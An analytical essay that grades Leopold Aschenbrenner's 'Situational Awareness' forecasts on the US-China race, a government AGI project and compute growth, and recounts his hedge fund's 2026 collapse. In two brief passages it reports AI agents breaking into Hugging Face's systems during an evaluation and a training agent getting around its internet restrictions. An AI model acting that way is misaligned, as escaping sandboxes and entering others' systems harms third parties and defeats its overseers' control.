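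At half an OOM a year, three to six months of algorithmic progress are worth a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, far less than 10 to 100. But a lag in test scores isn't the same as a lag in methods. Suppose a Chinese developer trains with a tenth of the compute and is only six months behind. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, six months is half an OOM, so the developer's methods would have to be about three times as efficient as the American ones. Or it may be distilling American models, which would make its methods look better than they are. Edison finds the allegations of distillation credible, and argues that a lead gives no lasting advantage if others can cheaply distil it.

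A commenter replied that investors clearly see a moat, and that open models are too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. The disagreement is partly about what the lead is for. Three months is a short advantage for selling software, but in the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes, effective compute grows by 5 OOMs a year, so a lead of three to six months would be worth 1.25 to 2.5 OOMs. Rivals also could not distil a company's best model if it were kept in-house. The small gap of 2026 is therefore strong evidence against his forecast about open models, but weaker evidence against his fear of what a short lead could do later.

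Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete through its own industry as well as through theft. He said it could make good enough chips with an older manufacturing process, at two to three times the cost for the same performance, and that it had built about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Harris judges him broadly right on both. Commenters on the evaluation dispute the claim about chips and add that Chinese spending on AI is tiny by American standards. They also say that Beijing has discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei, its national champion. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably not do that. A forecaster can measure how much a country could build, but Aschenbrenner's race also requires the Chinese leadership to want AGI above almost everything else. He conceded this when he wrote of what would happen "if and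 when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI.

### What a lead is worth in war

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He puts the technology gap at 20 to 30 years and says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

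For a one-year lead to be worth 20 or 30 years, military technology would have to advance 20 to 30 times as fast as usual, and for a three-year lead, 7 to 10 times as fast. He imagines a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual pace, so on his own figures a two-year lead would match the one in the Gulf War but a one-year lead would not. He also says a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. At ten times the usual pace, six months are worth five years, so that claim rests on surprise weapons such as superhuman hacking rather than on the general pace of technology.

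His estimate of a tenfold speed-up in AI research was already uncertain, but he could at least argue for it from the number of chips and the compute that experiments need. He offers no comparable estimate for weapons, which armies have to build in quantity, test and train people to use. He expects robot factories to remove much of this delay, and he acknowledges that nobody knows "the limits of science" or all the frictions. He also thinks superintelligence would find a rival's submarines, making it possible to destroy its nuclear forces before they could strike back, but we can't estimate how long that would take by counting effective compute.

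His argument also depends on the rival not attacking first. In a note, he says states have a strong incentive to disable each other's clusters before one of them gains a permanent lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, focuses on this problem. It argues that a state would see a rival's approach to a monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The state could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI because it would invite such attacks.

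The threat of sabotage is a good objection to the idea that a country can build a lead and then use it, but the deterrent has weaknesses. The saboteur would have to know when its rival was close and be willing to attack the territory of a nuclear power. It would also have to hit more than one site, since Epoch AI already tracks about a hundred large AI data centres, mostly in the United States. The objection is strongest if the government builds the single giant cluster that Aschenbrenner expects.

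### From a warning to a government project

Aschenbrenner expects the project to follow startling progress in AI models, soaring AI revenue, and then a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. He expects the mood in Washington to become "somber" around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, he predicts, the leading laboratories will have merged more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure site, and Congress will have provided trillions of dollars for chips and power.

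Something close to the frightening demonstration has happened. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. The incident allows a partial test of his forecast, which draws on two precedents for how governments respond to a warning. During Covid, the United States went from dismissing the threat to spending trillions within a few weeks. With the atomic bomb, Albert Einstein wrote to the president in August 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941, 28 months after the letter. Counting from July 2026, a project would have started by that autumn on the Covid timeline, or would start in November 2028 on the atomic one. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted",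 so the atomic timeline is the fairer reading, and November 2028 falls just within his window.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which officials likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Genesis uses AI to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, but does not aim to build AGI. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for the mission from over 5,000 applications, according to Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026). Universities lead 168 and companies lead 19. Federal commitments exceed $5 billion, about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in two and a half days.

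In October the White House held a science summit and announced a set of science initiatives (The White House, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century*, 2026). AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and others pledged over $1 billion to Genesis. 72news.ru's *Белый дом объявил о более чем 1 млрд долларов для миссии Genesis* (2026), citing Axios, describes the summit as an attempt to get business to pay for more research while federal spending on it falls. Aschenbrenner had instead expected Congress to pay for the companies' chips.

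The government's response to the danger itself has been lighter still. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to 72news.ru, Mark Zuckerberg wrote the accord, which his company, Meta, also signed. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under his adviser Jay Clayton. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, citing press reports of its charter, lists its areas as biosafety, energy, finance, transport and other services. The group may consider making laboratories report security breaches to the government, and it must give the president a report on AI risks within 120 days, or by about February 2027. Several influential Republican senators learned of the group only when Trump announced it. On 5 November the Justice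 Department launched a task force meant partly to protect American AI from foreign states, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

These names could confuse anyone who grades the forecast in 2028. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" as the official term, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). A federal AI programme can now share a name with what Aschenbrenner predicted without resembling it. He also made the forecast harder to grade by writing that "some form of" project would do, and that it might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. By that loose standard, the project has partly begun. Dubach notes that Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract and that Claude was the first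 model allowed on classified networks. The New Atlantis saw OpenAI's Stargate programme as a step towards the project, though private investors are paying for it. A grader should look for the features Aschenbrenner described, which are a merged effort, a secure site and public money on a huge scale. None of them exists, and the forecast runs until the end of 2028.

Congress would have to approve the money, and the November elections have changed who controls it. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports early counts that give Democrats at least 54 of the 100 senators and 252 of the 435 representatives. Novak expects them to investigate the technology companies' dealings with Trump. This could lead to more control of the laboratories or to a stalemate in which nobody funds anything. Aschenbrenner says the project will come whoever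 is in office, and the next two years will test that claim more than the rest of his argument.

### Allies, exports and talks

Aschenbrenner wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries to pool their talent, chips and industry with the United States, and he wanted the big clusters built in America, not in dictatorships. The essays present this coalition of democracies both as a forecast and as a "free variable" that leaders may or may not bring about, so it is hard to score.

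American policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction, toward looser chip controls. Dubach records that the Trump administration dropped a rule limiting worldwide chip exports in May 2025. In November it approved 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Dubach counts the looser controls against Aschenbrenner's political forecasts. This is a little unfair, because locking down the laboratories and keeping clusters in the United States were mainly advice rather than predictions. But he did predict that officials would come to see AI as a matter of national survival, and officials who believed that would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue.

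The government's site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* does open by declaring that America is in a race and intends to win it. But there the winner is "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem", and one of the listed policies is to export American technology, from chips to models, to allies and partners. A country wins this race for customers by selling as widely as possible. Aschenbrenner describes a race to be the first to build one decisive system, in which every sale risks leaking the technology.

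He thought an international treaty on AI safety was "fanciful" while the race was close, since either side could break out and gain a decisive lead. He expected a deal only after it became clear that the United States would win. Axios reported that in September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Neither limits what anyone may build, so they don't contradict his prediction. They do show that the two governments can discuss the danger before either has won, though he thought such talks would matter little against the pressure to race.

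### Whether companies can slow down by themselves

Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge partly because it could give up part of a lead to improve safety, for instance by delaying a training run by three to six months. He doubted that private laboratories would do this, because competition would push them to keep going.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down a little. OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of that month. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company paused further training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. During the same period, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. By November OpenAI had a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

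So companies can stop without orders from Washington, which Aschenbrenner had thought unlikely. But they stopped after their own systems had misbehaved, and mostly for weeks. At one OOM of effective compute a year, a two-week pause sets a company back 0.04 OOMs and a six-month pause sets it back half an OOM. Six months is the longest lag that Edison gives for the open models, so a company that paused alone for that long could lose its entire lead. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives room for caution, but it doesn't show that a government would use that room, since one that sees the race as a matter of survival has its own reasons to keep going.

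### The case against the race story

Aschenbrenner says his claim about the project is "not normative, but descriptive". The main complaint of the forum user GideonF in *Against Aschenbrenner* is that describing AI as a threat to the nation helps to make it one, because once officials believe that survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. The argument draws on Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity, from the control of atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. In the attempts that failed, governments had put national security ahead of the common danger.

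GideonF counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and 6 of "humanity", which shows the emphasis but not whether it is mistaken. The history of international cooperation is better evidence, and it is mixed. GideonF lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes. No country had to give up a military advantage to save the ozone layer, so that case is weak evidence about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner cites the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in support of his own view, because the United States offered them from a position of strength.

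Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University makes a more factual objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds little evidence that China's leaders are trying to win a race to AGI, and warns that the story of such a race could start one. Comments on Harris's evaluation about Chinese spending and chip imports also support his doubt that China's leaders are racing. Harris nevertheless finds that competition between the two countries has intensified, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Both findings can be right, since companies can compete fiercely without either government making AGI its top priority.

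Others object to the essays' rhetoric. *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness* calls their narratives "propaganda-esque" and nationalistic, without alleging bad intent, and argues that this makes the warnings easier to dismiss. A commenter complained that the post doesn't engage with Aschenbrenner's claims. The objection to his rhetoric is most serious for the later chapters, because he has no measurements there that a reader could accept while ignoring the tone. If the comparison with 1939 is wrong, he has little other support for a date of 2027 or 2028.

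Dubach argues that states may not be able to control AI as they controlled nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are hard to make and easy to guard. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without limit, and methods spread through published papers. But in *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that states could still agree to stop once enough of them saw that continuing meant self-destruction. He adds that keeping advanced chips in a few central clusters would keep that option open.

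Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and the only part of this dispute that counting compute helps to assess. If methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a limit on training compute would have to fall tenfold every two years to keep ruling out the same abilities. On Epoch AI's higher estimate, which includes post-training, it would have to fall tenfold every year. A treaty that controlled only chips would therefore delay a given ability for some years, and for longer if the signatories also slowed research into training with less compute.

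## The essays' hedge fund, and whether forecasts bring about the investment they predict

The US government has not funded an AGI project, but private investors have put a great deal of money into AI, and Aschenbrenner soon became one of them. His hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, shares the essays' title and most of their outlook. According to the blogger kiankyars (2026), the firm dates its founding to September 2024, three months after the essays came out. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the initial backing at about $225 million.

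Aschenbrenner had never managed money professionally. He told investors that share prices did not yet reflect what was coming. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that if prices came to reflect AGI overnight, an investor could perhaps make a hundredfold return.

### What the fund bought

The essays forecast a scramble for chips and electricity, so he mostly bought shares in companies that supply them. In mid-2025 he held stakes in the chip makers Intel and Broadcom, the power company Vista, and Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that runs data centres. According to Fortune (2026), the fund's largest holding by March 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. He also bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, because he expected AI to replace their products.

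Large investment managers must report their American holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, on Form 13F. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP* lists the fund's totals up to March 2026, and Aschenbrenner reported $20.2 billion for the end of June.

| End of quarter | Reported value | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $4.1 billion | 28 holdings |
| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | 29 holdings |
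| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | $8.5 billion of options that pay off if chip makers' shares fall |
| June 2026 | $20.2 billion | $11.3 billion in two memory makers, SanDisk and Micron |

*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) gives the March breakdown. These totals are a poor guide to the fund's size because they leave out short sales and foreign shares, include shares bought with borrowed money, and count an option at the value of the shares it covers. Counted this way, bets that chip makers' shares would fall made up 62% of the March total.

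Press accounts of the fund's peak size in the summer of 2026 also disagree. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) gives $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, gives "more than $20bn". The returns Aschenbrenner reported to investors suggest a figure in between. The fund lost 67% in July and had about $10 billion left. If nobody added or withdrew money, it began the month with 10 / 0.33, or about $30 billion.

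The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, 270% in the first five months of 2026, and 439% in the first six. The last two figures imply a gain of 46% in June (5.39 / 3.70 = 1.46).

### July 2026

He had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's own money, Roytburg reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Suppose a fund has $1 of its own and borrows $3 to buy $4 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $3.60, the debt is still $3, and the fund's own money has shrunk to 60 cents, a 40% loss. The fund now holds six dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, and to get back to four it has to sell $1.20 of shares, a third of what it holds, in a falling market. If the shares had instead fallen by 25% from the price it paid, the fund would have lost all of its own money.

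In July the fund's largest holdings fell by 35 to 47%, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Nelinkertainen vipu kaatoi hetkessä tähtisijoittajan tekoälyrahaston* (2026), a Finnish account of the collapse. It attributes the fall partly to the American listing of SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, and partly to lenders' doubts that companies could keep financing the building boom at current interest rates. The annual cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to about 8.55% of the insured debt. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies about an even chance of default within five years. The software companies he had bet against also rose, so his hedges lost money too.

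On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the sell-off offered the best opportunities since early 2025 and asked for new money by 1 August, but none arrived. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and were selling those shares short, betting that he would have to sell. His banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Before trading opened on 30 July, he sold most of his public portfolio to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, at more than 10% below market prices. According to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, he wrote to investors comparing the episode to a bank run and taking full responsibility.

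With that much borrowing, falls of 35 to 47% should have wiped the fund out. It presumably survived because he sold some shares on the way down and because part of its money was in private companies. The most valuable of these was Anthropic, where the fund's stake was worth about $5 billion.

The fund soon resumed investing, with a $400 million bet in early August. It lost 65% over the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. Those figures are consistent with the 439% gain, since 5.39 × 0.35 = 1.89. By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors that would include raising money in 2027 and borrowing again. He has said that any new borrowing would be at lower levels, according to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, and he is hiring a chief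 risk officer. The SEC has subpoenaed the fund's banks about its trades and borrowing. Reuters' *US SEC subpoenas Wall Street lenders over Situational Awareness meltdown, source says* (2026) notes that this does not imply that anyone broke the law.

Investors' returns depended on when they joined. The Free Press cites a June report that the fund had gained 1,000% since it opened. On that figure, an investor from the first day had about 5.6 times their money at the end of September, while one who joined at the start of July had 35 cents left of each dollar invested. Most of the money must have come in late, because $225 million growing at the fund's reported returns would have reached only about $3.6 billion by the end of June.

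### Why the returns don't test the forecast

*Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) quotes the firm's stated premise that AI will be the main driver of global market returns over the next decade. This could be true whether AGI arrives in 2027, in 2045 or never, so long as companies keep buying chips. A profit on memory shares is therefore weak evidence about AGI. Suppose a reader gave AGI by 2027 a 33% chance, and thought the fund's gains were 1.2 times as likely if AGI was coming by then as if companies were merely building data centres. The gains should then raise the reader's estimate to about 37%.

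The fund is a poor test even of the spending forecast. A share rises when a company does better than investors expected, so compute could grow exactly on trend while the shares of chip makers fall. Aschenbrenner also had to pick the right suppliers at the right time. Early in 2025 he reported about $459 million in options on Intel. Intel's shares climbed that summer after two events that counting OOMs would not have predicted, an investment by the federal government and Nvidia's purchase of a $5 billion stake.

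The fund's collapse is equally poor evidence about the essays' forecasts. Stanciuc argues that poor risk management undid the fund, and that the fund's thesis about infrastructure may well be right. This is mostly fair, since the rate at which developers were adding compute did not change in July, and the large technology companies spent more in the third quarter than ever before. But some of the selling reflected doubts about whether borrowers such as CoreWeave could pay for their data centres, and the essays' spending forecast for 2028 depends on somebody paying for much larger ones.

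### How a forecast could make itself true

Aschenbrenner's role as an investor raises a larger question about forecasts of compute, since they are forecasts of what people will buy. They could feed on themselves in four steps:

1. A forecast that more compute will bring far more valuable AI raises the returns that investors expect.
2. Investors and companies put more money into chips and data centres.
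3. Developers train models with more compute, so the trend continues.
4. The longer trend makes the forecast look more reliable, and people invest more.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called a belief of this kind a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money, which is what Aschenbrenner thought had happened to his fund. Strictly, Merton's term covers only beliefs that are false at first, and a compute forecast could be right from the start if AI was going to earn enough to pay for its chips anyway.

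Donald MacKenzie, also a sociologist, studied how this works with financial models in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). In 1973 economists published a formula for the price of an option, and an options exchange opened in Chicago. At first, market prices differed considerably from the formula's. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it and to trade against anyone whose prices were out of line, and within a few years the fit was close. MacKenzie also described a case in which using the theory made it less accurate. In the 1980s many funds followed portfolio insurance, a strategy, derived from the same theory, of selling as prices fell. When prices dropped sharply in October 1987, their selling probably deepened the crash, and prices stopped moving as smoothly as the theory assumed.

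Both effects appear at Situational Awareness. According to The Free Press, investors studied the fund's filings to buy whatever Aschenbrenner was buying. That would have raised the prices of his holdings and made his judgment look better. In July, traders used their knowledge of his holdings against him.

MacKenzie's traders could compare an option's price with a formula, but Jens Beckert's *Imagined Futures* (2016) is about decisions for which nobody has a reliable formula, such as whether to fund an untried technology. Beckert argues that investors facing such decisions act on "fictional expectations", stories about the future that they treat as if they were true. He calls them fictional because nobody can know yet whether they are true, not because they are false. A story that enough people share lets them coordinate, so that one company builds a factory because it trusts others to build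 what the factory needs. The 2024 essays, which compared AI to schoolchildren and remote workers, gave investors a story of this kind, and the chart of effective compute made the story look like a calculation.

In the 1990s Harro van Lente, who studied technological expectations, described how engineers win support for a technology by making promises about it. Once a sponsor accepts a promise, it becomes a requirement, and engineers who miss it are seen as falling behind. Something close to this has happened with AI models. The tenfold increase in compute began as an observation about past models, but by 2025, if a laboratory increased compute by less, people took it as a sign that scaling had failed.

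### Moore's law as a roadmap

The best-documented example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Each new generation of chips requires machines, materials and design software from many companies, and each company has to start work years before it can sell anything. If the lithography machines are ready two years before the materials, somebody loses a lot of money.

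In the 1990s the American chip industry dealt with this by publishing a roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. It started from the trend, specified how small components would have to be in each coming generation, and listed the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. Suppliers then worked on those problems to a common timetable. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would lose to competitors if they fell behind it. In the late 1990s they raced to beat the roadmap, and successive editions moved its dates earlier.

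For decades the forecast helped produce the progress it described, but belief was not enough to keep the trend going forever. Each generation cost more to develop, fewer manufacturers could afford the leading edge, and the industry published the last edition of that roadmap in 2016.

AI compute has no such roadmap. Aschenbrenner's table of training clusters up to 2030 resembles one, but nobody agreed to it and no supplier has to meet it. More importantly, the chip industry was forecasting its own output, and it could assign more engineers to meet the forecast. People who believe in compute forecasts can likewise buy more chips and hire researchers to find more efficient methods, but they can't change how much better a model gets from ten times the compute, or how much compute it takes to do a researcher's job. Their belief can therefore help keep effective compute growing, which is the first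 premise of Aschenbrenner's argument, but it doesn't make it more likely that this growth leads to AGI, as he claims.

### Whether the essays caused the spending

If twice the money buys twice the compute, the essays would have to raise spending by 26% to add 0.1 OOMs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025. For the essays to have raised the four companies' spending by 26%, about $85 billion of that total would have to be due to them.

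The timing makes this implausible. On the day the essays came out, Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that the acceleration had begun with ChatGPT, and pointed to an Nvidia earnings call a year earlier that was followed by a 25% rise in its shares. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. In March The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data centre that might cost $100 billion. Aschenbrenner cited both plans in the essays as evidence for his forecast. The four companies' spending did grow fastest after June 2024, but by then reasoning models and rising AI revenue had given them other reasons to spend.

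Executives have mostly attributed their spending to demand and competition. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that spending too little was a much greater risk than spending too much, partly because the company could use the data centres for other things. An executive can hold this view without believing in AGI by 2027, as long as they expect competitors to keep building. Such statements are imperfect evidence, since a company would rather tell shareholders that it is responding to demand than that an essay excited its managers.

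A laboratory's fundraising documents are more revealing, because they are meant to raise expectations. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a pitch to investors in which Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic estimated that training would take around 10^25 FLOP, and warned that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch up. It was using a compute forecast to raise money for compute fourteen months before the essays appeared. Sam Altman made a similar argument in *Three Observations* in February 2025, writing that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

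Forecasts of compute have probably helped cause spending on compute, but the ones that mattered most came from the laboratories. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to pay for GPT-3 in 2020, before there was any market for it. One expert on AI governance told Fortune that the essays packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. The essays may have spread that wisdom to investors sooner, and at least one investor, Graham Duncan, found them provocative and put his own money into the fund.

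The fund itself supplied little new capital. When it bought CoreWeave shares on the stock market, the money went to the sellers, not to CoreWeave. A higher share price helps a company that issues new shares, but everything listed in the fund's June filing was worth less than 3% of what the four large companies expect to spend in 2026. The fund could finance compute more directly by investing in private companies, and it backed Anthropic and the chip start-up MatX.

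The effect on a small company can be much larger. In his investor letter of November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted that spare computing power would become far more valuable, and recommended SharonAI, a little-known company that rents it out. The shares rose by more than 50% within days, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. At that price, SharonAI could raise a given sum by issuing a third fewer shares than before. His fund also claims to have brokered the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix. These are cases of a forecaster helping to bring about what he forecast, though the effect on the world's total compute would be tiny.

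### The day investors doubted the story

If belief in compute sustains the spending, a shock to that belief should reduce it. Such a shock came on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each and excluding earlier research and experiments. Many investors concluded that the best models might not need so many expensive chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, cutting its value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company.

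Aschenbrenner had already counted on efficiency gains, which can affect chip sales in two ways. Developers may settle for a model of the same quality and buy fewer chips, or they may spend as much as before, or even more, to build a better model because each chip now achieves more. The investors who sold Nvidia shares feared the first outcome.

The large technology companies chose the second. Within two weeks, Google announced plans to spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. Nvidia regained about half of its loss the day after the fall. Belief in ever-growing compute clearly affected Nvidia's share price, since nothing else could explain a $600 billion fall between a Friday and a Monday, but the fall did not reduce the companies' spending.

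Aschenbrenner and his director of research, Carl Shulman, had been following DeepSeek and thought the sell-off was an overreaction, so they bought. Duncan told Fortune that a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine". If so, Aschenbrenner's forecast was supporting prices by influencing other investors' decisions as well as his own.

In 2025 the big companies paid for most of their data centres out of their own earnings, so they could ignore a bad day on the stock market. Borrowers can't do this as easily. At July 2026 prices, lenders to CoreWeave will want several percentage points of extra interest, and the four large companies have also begun to sell bonds on a huge scale. As lenders supply more of the money, a loss of confidence should slow the growth of compute sooner than it did in 2025.

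### Money where his forecast was

Aschenbrenner gains if other people believe him, because his fund's holdings rise when investors expect more spending on AI. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that many people who agree with Aschenbrenner still disapprove of his raising money on AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, where Aschenbrenner began, complained that his talk of a race to AGI becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy and that a fund of this size provides meaningful capital for the race. The evidence for the claim about capital is weak, since most of the fund's purchases gave AI companies no money.

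His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that Aschenbrenner was backing his views with his own money. A spokesperson for the fund said in 2025 that almost all of his net worth was in it. This is good evidence that he was sincere, and July 2026 showed that he could lose a great deal by being wrong about prices. Even so, having so much money in one idea gives him a reason to promote it, and may make it hard for him to notice evidence against it. The investment also backs his forecast of spending on data centres rather than his forecast that machines will do AI researchers' jobs, so he can get rich even if the second never comes true.

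The conflict is sharpest over Anthropic. It is one of the fund's largest bets, and Aschenbrenner is married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In the letter that reached the press a week later, Aschenbrenner called the company "shockingly cheap", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. Bloomberg reports that he also told investors the fund might reduce its stake in Anthropic, though he remained very optimistic about the company at its initial offering price. A high price now benefits an investor who plans to sell, even if the price later falls.

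The letter projects that Anthropic's run rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if governments or the industry restrict AI heavily. The higher figure is 15 times the current rate, so revenue would have to double about every three months. With steady growth, Anthropic would take in roughly $410 billion in 2027, or about $205 billion in the restricted case. Analysts expect $130 billion. Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts, so in early 2028 anyone will be able to compare these three totals with its actual revenue.
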